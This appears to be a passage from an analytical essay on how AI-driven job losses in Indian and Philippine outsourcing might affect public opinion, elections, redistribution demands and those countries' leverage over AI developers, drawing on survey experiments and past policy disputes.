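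Watching AI do their own job may affect workers' political views more than reading about it. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers saw a video of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The video affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. A software tester in Pune whose employer introduces an AI agent sees a similar demonstration every working day.

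In *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, Ehret (2022) asked 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China which algorithm in each of five pairs the government should prohibit. The algorithms varied randomly in seven ways, including how many jobs they threatened or created, whether they discriminated and whether they collected data without consent. Both the economic and the ethical features strongly affected people's choices.

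This suggests that the threat of unemployment can make people in several countries more willing to prohibit an algorithm. But respondents had to prohibit one of each pair, so their answers do not show how many wanted to prohibit either one. The data date from 2019, before most people had used a language model, and the Indian respondents were mainly urban, educated men.

All these experiments measure reactions to a few paragraphs, a video or a hypothetical choice. Losing a salary for a year is a much stronger experience, so the small effects on policy preferences do not rule out a large reaction to real job losses.

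### Losses turn people against AI

Large job losses could cause a backlash if people who lose their jobs to AI blame it and vote accordingly. Colantone says that the losers of globalisation and automation "tend to display similar reactions in terms of voting". Chinese imports increased support for trade protection in the United States, so mass job losses from AI could increase support for restrictions on AI. Battiston and colleagues also found demand for intervention, which supports this argument.

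However, the European vote went to parties that campaigned against things other than AI, and very few of the people who wanted intervention on AI acted on that view. Battiston and colleagues also found that the main parties in their three countries rarely mention AI in their programmes or social media posts. They suggest that politicians are cautious partly because no one yet knows who will gain and lose in the long term. Large, visible job losses in Manila or Bengaluru would reduce that uncertainty.

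If there were a backlash, the government would probably restrict the AI that domestic companies use, such as an Indian bank's chatbot, because that is what it can regulate. These restrictions would do little to help people who serve foreign clients.

### Growth and competition keep them supportive

Indian and Philippine officials mostly present AI as a source of growth that their countries must take advantage of before others do. NITI Aayog, for example, argues that the number of technology jobs in India depends on how quickly the country acts. On this view, job losses would be a reason to adopt AI faster.

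Exporters have a strong reason to agree. In the earlier contact-centre example, human agents in the Philippines cost $1.50 per contact, and a cheaper AI lowered the average to $1.20. If the Philippines banned the AI and Vietnam allowed it, clients could save 20% by moving. The Philippines would lose the jobs the ban was meant to protect, and suppliers would make that argument forcefully.

Most voters also don't work in outsourcing. A shopkeeper in Bihar may use AI to translate messages or draft a loan application, and would lose that help if the government restricted it. Prices mattered in the experiment by Magistro and colleagues, which suggests that such benefits could win support for AI, although farmers and shopkeepers in India may not judge them as Americans and Canadians do.

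People who were optimistic about AI before any large job losses may not stay optimistic after them, though. Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with their government, even though Colantone describes the companies that adopted robots as dynamic and successful. Fear of falling behind may also last longer than hope of growth, because a supplier can be certain that its rivals use AI even if it is unsure whether AI will make the country richer. A government could then keep promoting AI after much of the public had lost its optimism.

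### Demands shift to sharing the gains

People could accept AI and still demand a larger share of the money it makes. Colantone's hope that automation could pay for redistribution is one form of this idea. Governments could pursue a larger share through taxes on AI services, funds for displaced workers, cheap access to advanced models, or a requirement to build data centres locally.

Of the people who signed a petition, 52% chose the one that called for both promoting AI and protecting workers, compared with 36% for the pessimistic one and 12% for the optimistic one. Reading any of the three political statements slightly raised support for redistribution and education. In an online experiment with 1,041 working-age people in Britain, direct exposure to generative AI made attitudes to it more positive and increased support for progressive social policy.

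The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1983 that unions usually accepted new technology. Their opposition tended to disappear once union leaders believed that the technology would not hurt their members or that employers would compensate members for the harm.

The experiment with videos of AI at work fits less well, because it changed support for regulation and an automation tax but not for ordinary redistribution. Respondents could favour an automation tax to share the gains or to slow the technology down, and their survey answers do not show which.

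In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed that AI developers pay royalties for training their models on copyrighted works. But in February 2026, the government's budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they use Indian data centres to serve customers. The tax holiday brings investment but reduces tax revenue, and data centres employ few people once they are built.

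A tax on AI services could also raise less than its supporters expect. Suppose 378,000 Filipinos lost their jobs, as in the earlier example of a 20% fall, and the government paid each $200 a month for a year. That would cost about $907 million. A 10% tax would raise that much only if customers in the Philippines spent $9.1 billion a year on AI, nearly 2% of GDP. The broadband company in Ohio would not pay the tax, because it buys and uses its AI agent in the United States.

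Demands for a share still seem more likely than a general turn against AI, because they would let governments respond to angry workers without giving up exports or investment. This judgement is based on incentives rather than on anything observed in either country.

### Few voters, but visible ones

One objection to all three expectations is that outsourcing workers are too few to matter in elections. In the table, every worker is assumed to be a registered voter who lives with two others.

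| | India | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Registered voters | About 970 million (2024) | About 68 million (2025) |
| Industry workers as a share of voters | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| Workers and their households | 1.8% | 8.3% |
| Households of workers displaced by a 20% fall | 0.4% | 1.7% |

In India, these voters could decide only a few parliamentary seats, mostly in the large IT cities. They could matter more in state politics, as the Karnataka bill suggests. In the Philippines, voters choose the president, vice-president and senators in nationwide elections, which can be close. Leni Robredo won the vice-presidency in 2016 by about 263,000 votes, fewer than the 378,000 jobs in the example.

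Small shifts also mattered in the United States. In a related research note, Autor and colleagues calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won the 2016 presidential election if Chinese import competition had grown half as much between 2000 and 2014, all else being equal.

Outsourcing staff are also unusually visible for a group of their size. Many live in large cities, speak English and use social media, so journalists can find them easily. Their jobs have been a route into the middle class, and the families who pay for an engineering degree in the hope of such a job far outnumber current employees.

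How jobs disappear could affect the political reaction as much as how many disappear. When one company dismisses 10,000 people, the date and the people affected are known, and they have an employer to protest against. If 20 companies each hire 500 fewer graduates, the same number of people miss out, but most never learn that the jobs would have existed. So far, the evidence that AI has reduced hiring is clearer than the evidence that it has reduced employment, which suggests a muted reaction.

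Jobseekers do sometimes protest. In January 2022, applicants for jobs on India's state railways blocked tracks and burned train coaches in Bihar over changes to the recruitment process. They had a common examination and one employer to blame, whereas applicants to private IT companies compete for jobs at many employers. A sudden end to campus recruitment by TCS and Infosys would be closer to the railway case than a gradual decline would.

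Even if workers are visibly angry about job losses, they may blame their employer or American politicians who want to move call centres back to the United States, rather than AI.

### Influence outside the two countries

The companies that develop the most advanced AI are mainly in the United States and China, and Indian and Filipino voters do not elect the governments that regulate those companies. A change in public opinion in India and the Philippines could affect AI development only through what their own governments control, such as market access, taxes, data rules and votes in international bodies. The rest of this section is mostly inference from how India has used these powers before.

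India has some leverage over AI companies because they want its more than 1.4 billion people as users, but the income per user is low. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT subscription in India for 399 rupees a month, about $4.50 at the time, and it later offered the plan free for a year. A hypothetical 20 million subscribers would bring in about $1.1 billion a year at $4.50 a month, compared with $4.8 billion at $20 a month. Indian companies that buy AI for their foreign clients could spend much more, but restricting those purchases would hurt India's exports.

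Two earlier disputes suggest what such leverage can achieve. In July 2021, India's central bank stopped Mastercard from adding customers because it had not stored payment data in India. Mastercard complied, and the bank lifted the ban the following year. In June 2020, India banned the Chinese video app TikTok, which had about 200 million users there, but TikTok still reached a billion monthly users worldwide in 2021. India could probably get AI companies to store data locally or lower their prices, since complying would cost them less than leaving. Losing the Indian market alone probably would not make them develop AI more slowly.

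Pressure from the United States could make taxes on American AI services hard to keep. India introduced a 6% levy on payments to foreign companies for online advertising in 2016 and abolished it in April 2025, during trade talks with Washington. The Philippines has less bargaining power but already has a suitable tax. Since June 2025 it has charged 12% value-added tax on digital services from foreign companies. Consumers may end up paying this tax, so it might not reduce the AI companies' profits.

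India gets less influence from its engineers than one might expect given how many it has. They work for AI companies abroad and in multinationals' offices in India, but a government facing large job losses would have little reason to stop them from taking some of the best jobs available. The United States also uses its visa rules to control how many of them can work there.

Each country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on technology are not binding. India and the Philippines also do not always vote together. In December 2023, India was one of four countries to vote against a resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed with 152 votes, including that of the Philippines. India's vote reflected its military interests, and its government would still have those interests when voting on limits to AI, even if it were worried about jobs in Bengaluru.

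AI summits depend even more on voluntary agreement. India co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025, and the United States declined to sign the final declaration. India could use such meetings to press for retraining funds or cheaper access to advanced models, and many poorer countries would have reason to support it. That pressure could shift the summits' agendas before it affected any developer's behavior.

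An international limit on the most advanced AI would need the consent of the United States and China, whatever India decided. But India's position could affect whether other countries saw the limit as fair or as an attempt by two powers to keep the technology for themselves. India's position would also matter more if the country came to host a large share of the world's computing power, because a limit that excluded India would be easier to evade if developers could train advanced models there. In October 2025, Google announced a $15 billion investment in an AI data centre hub in Visakhapatnam, India. But such investment would also give India a financial reason to oppose the limit.

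Job losses in Manila might affect AI development most by influencing American office workers, who vote in a country where the developers are based. If these workers saw hundreds of thousands of similar jobs disappear, they might take the threat to their own more seriously. Menon and Zhang found that forecasts barely changed Americans' views, but an actual collapse would be harder to dismiss. Americans might also conclude that AI had mainly replaced foreigners, and many might not mind, since Magistro and colleagues found a preference for AI over offshoring.
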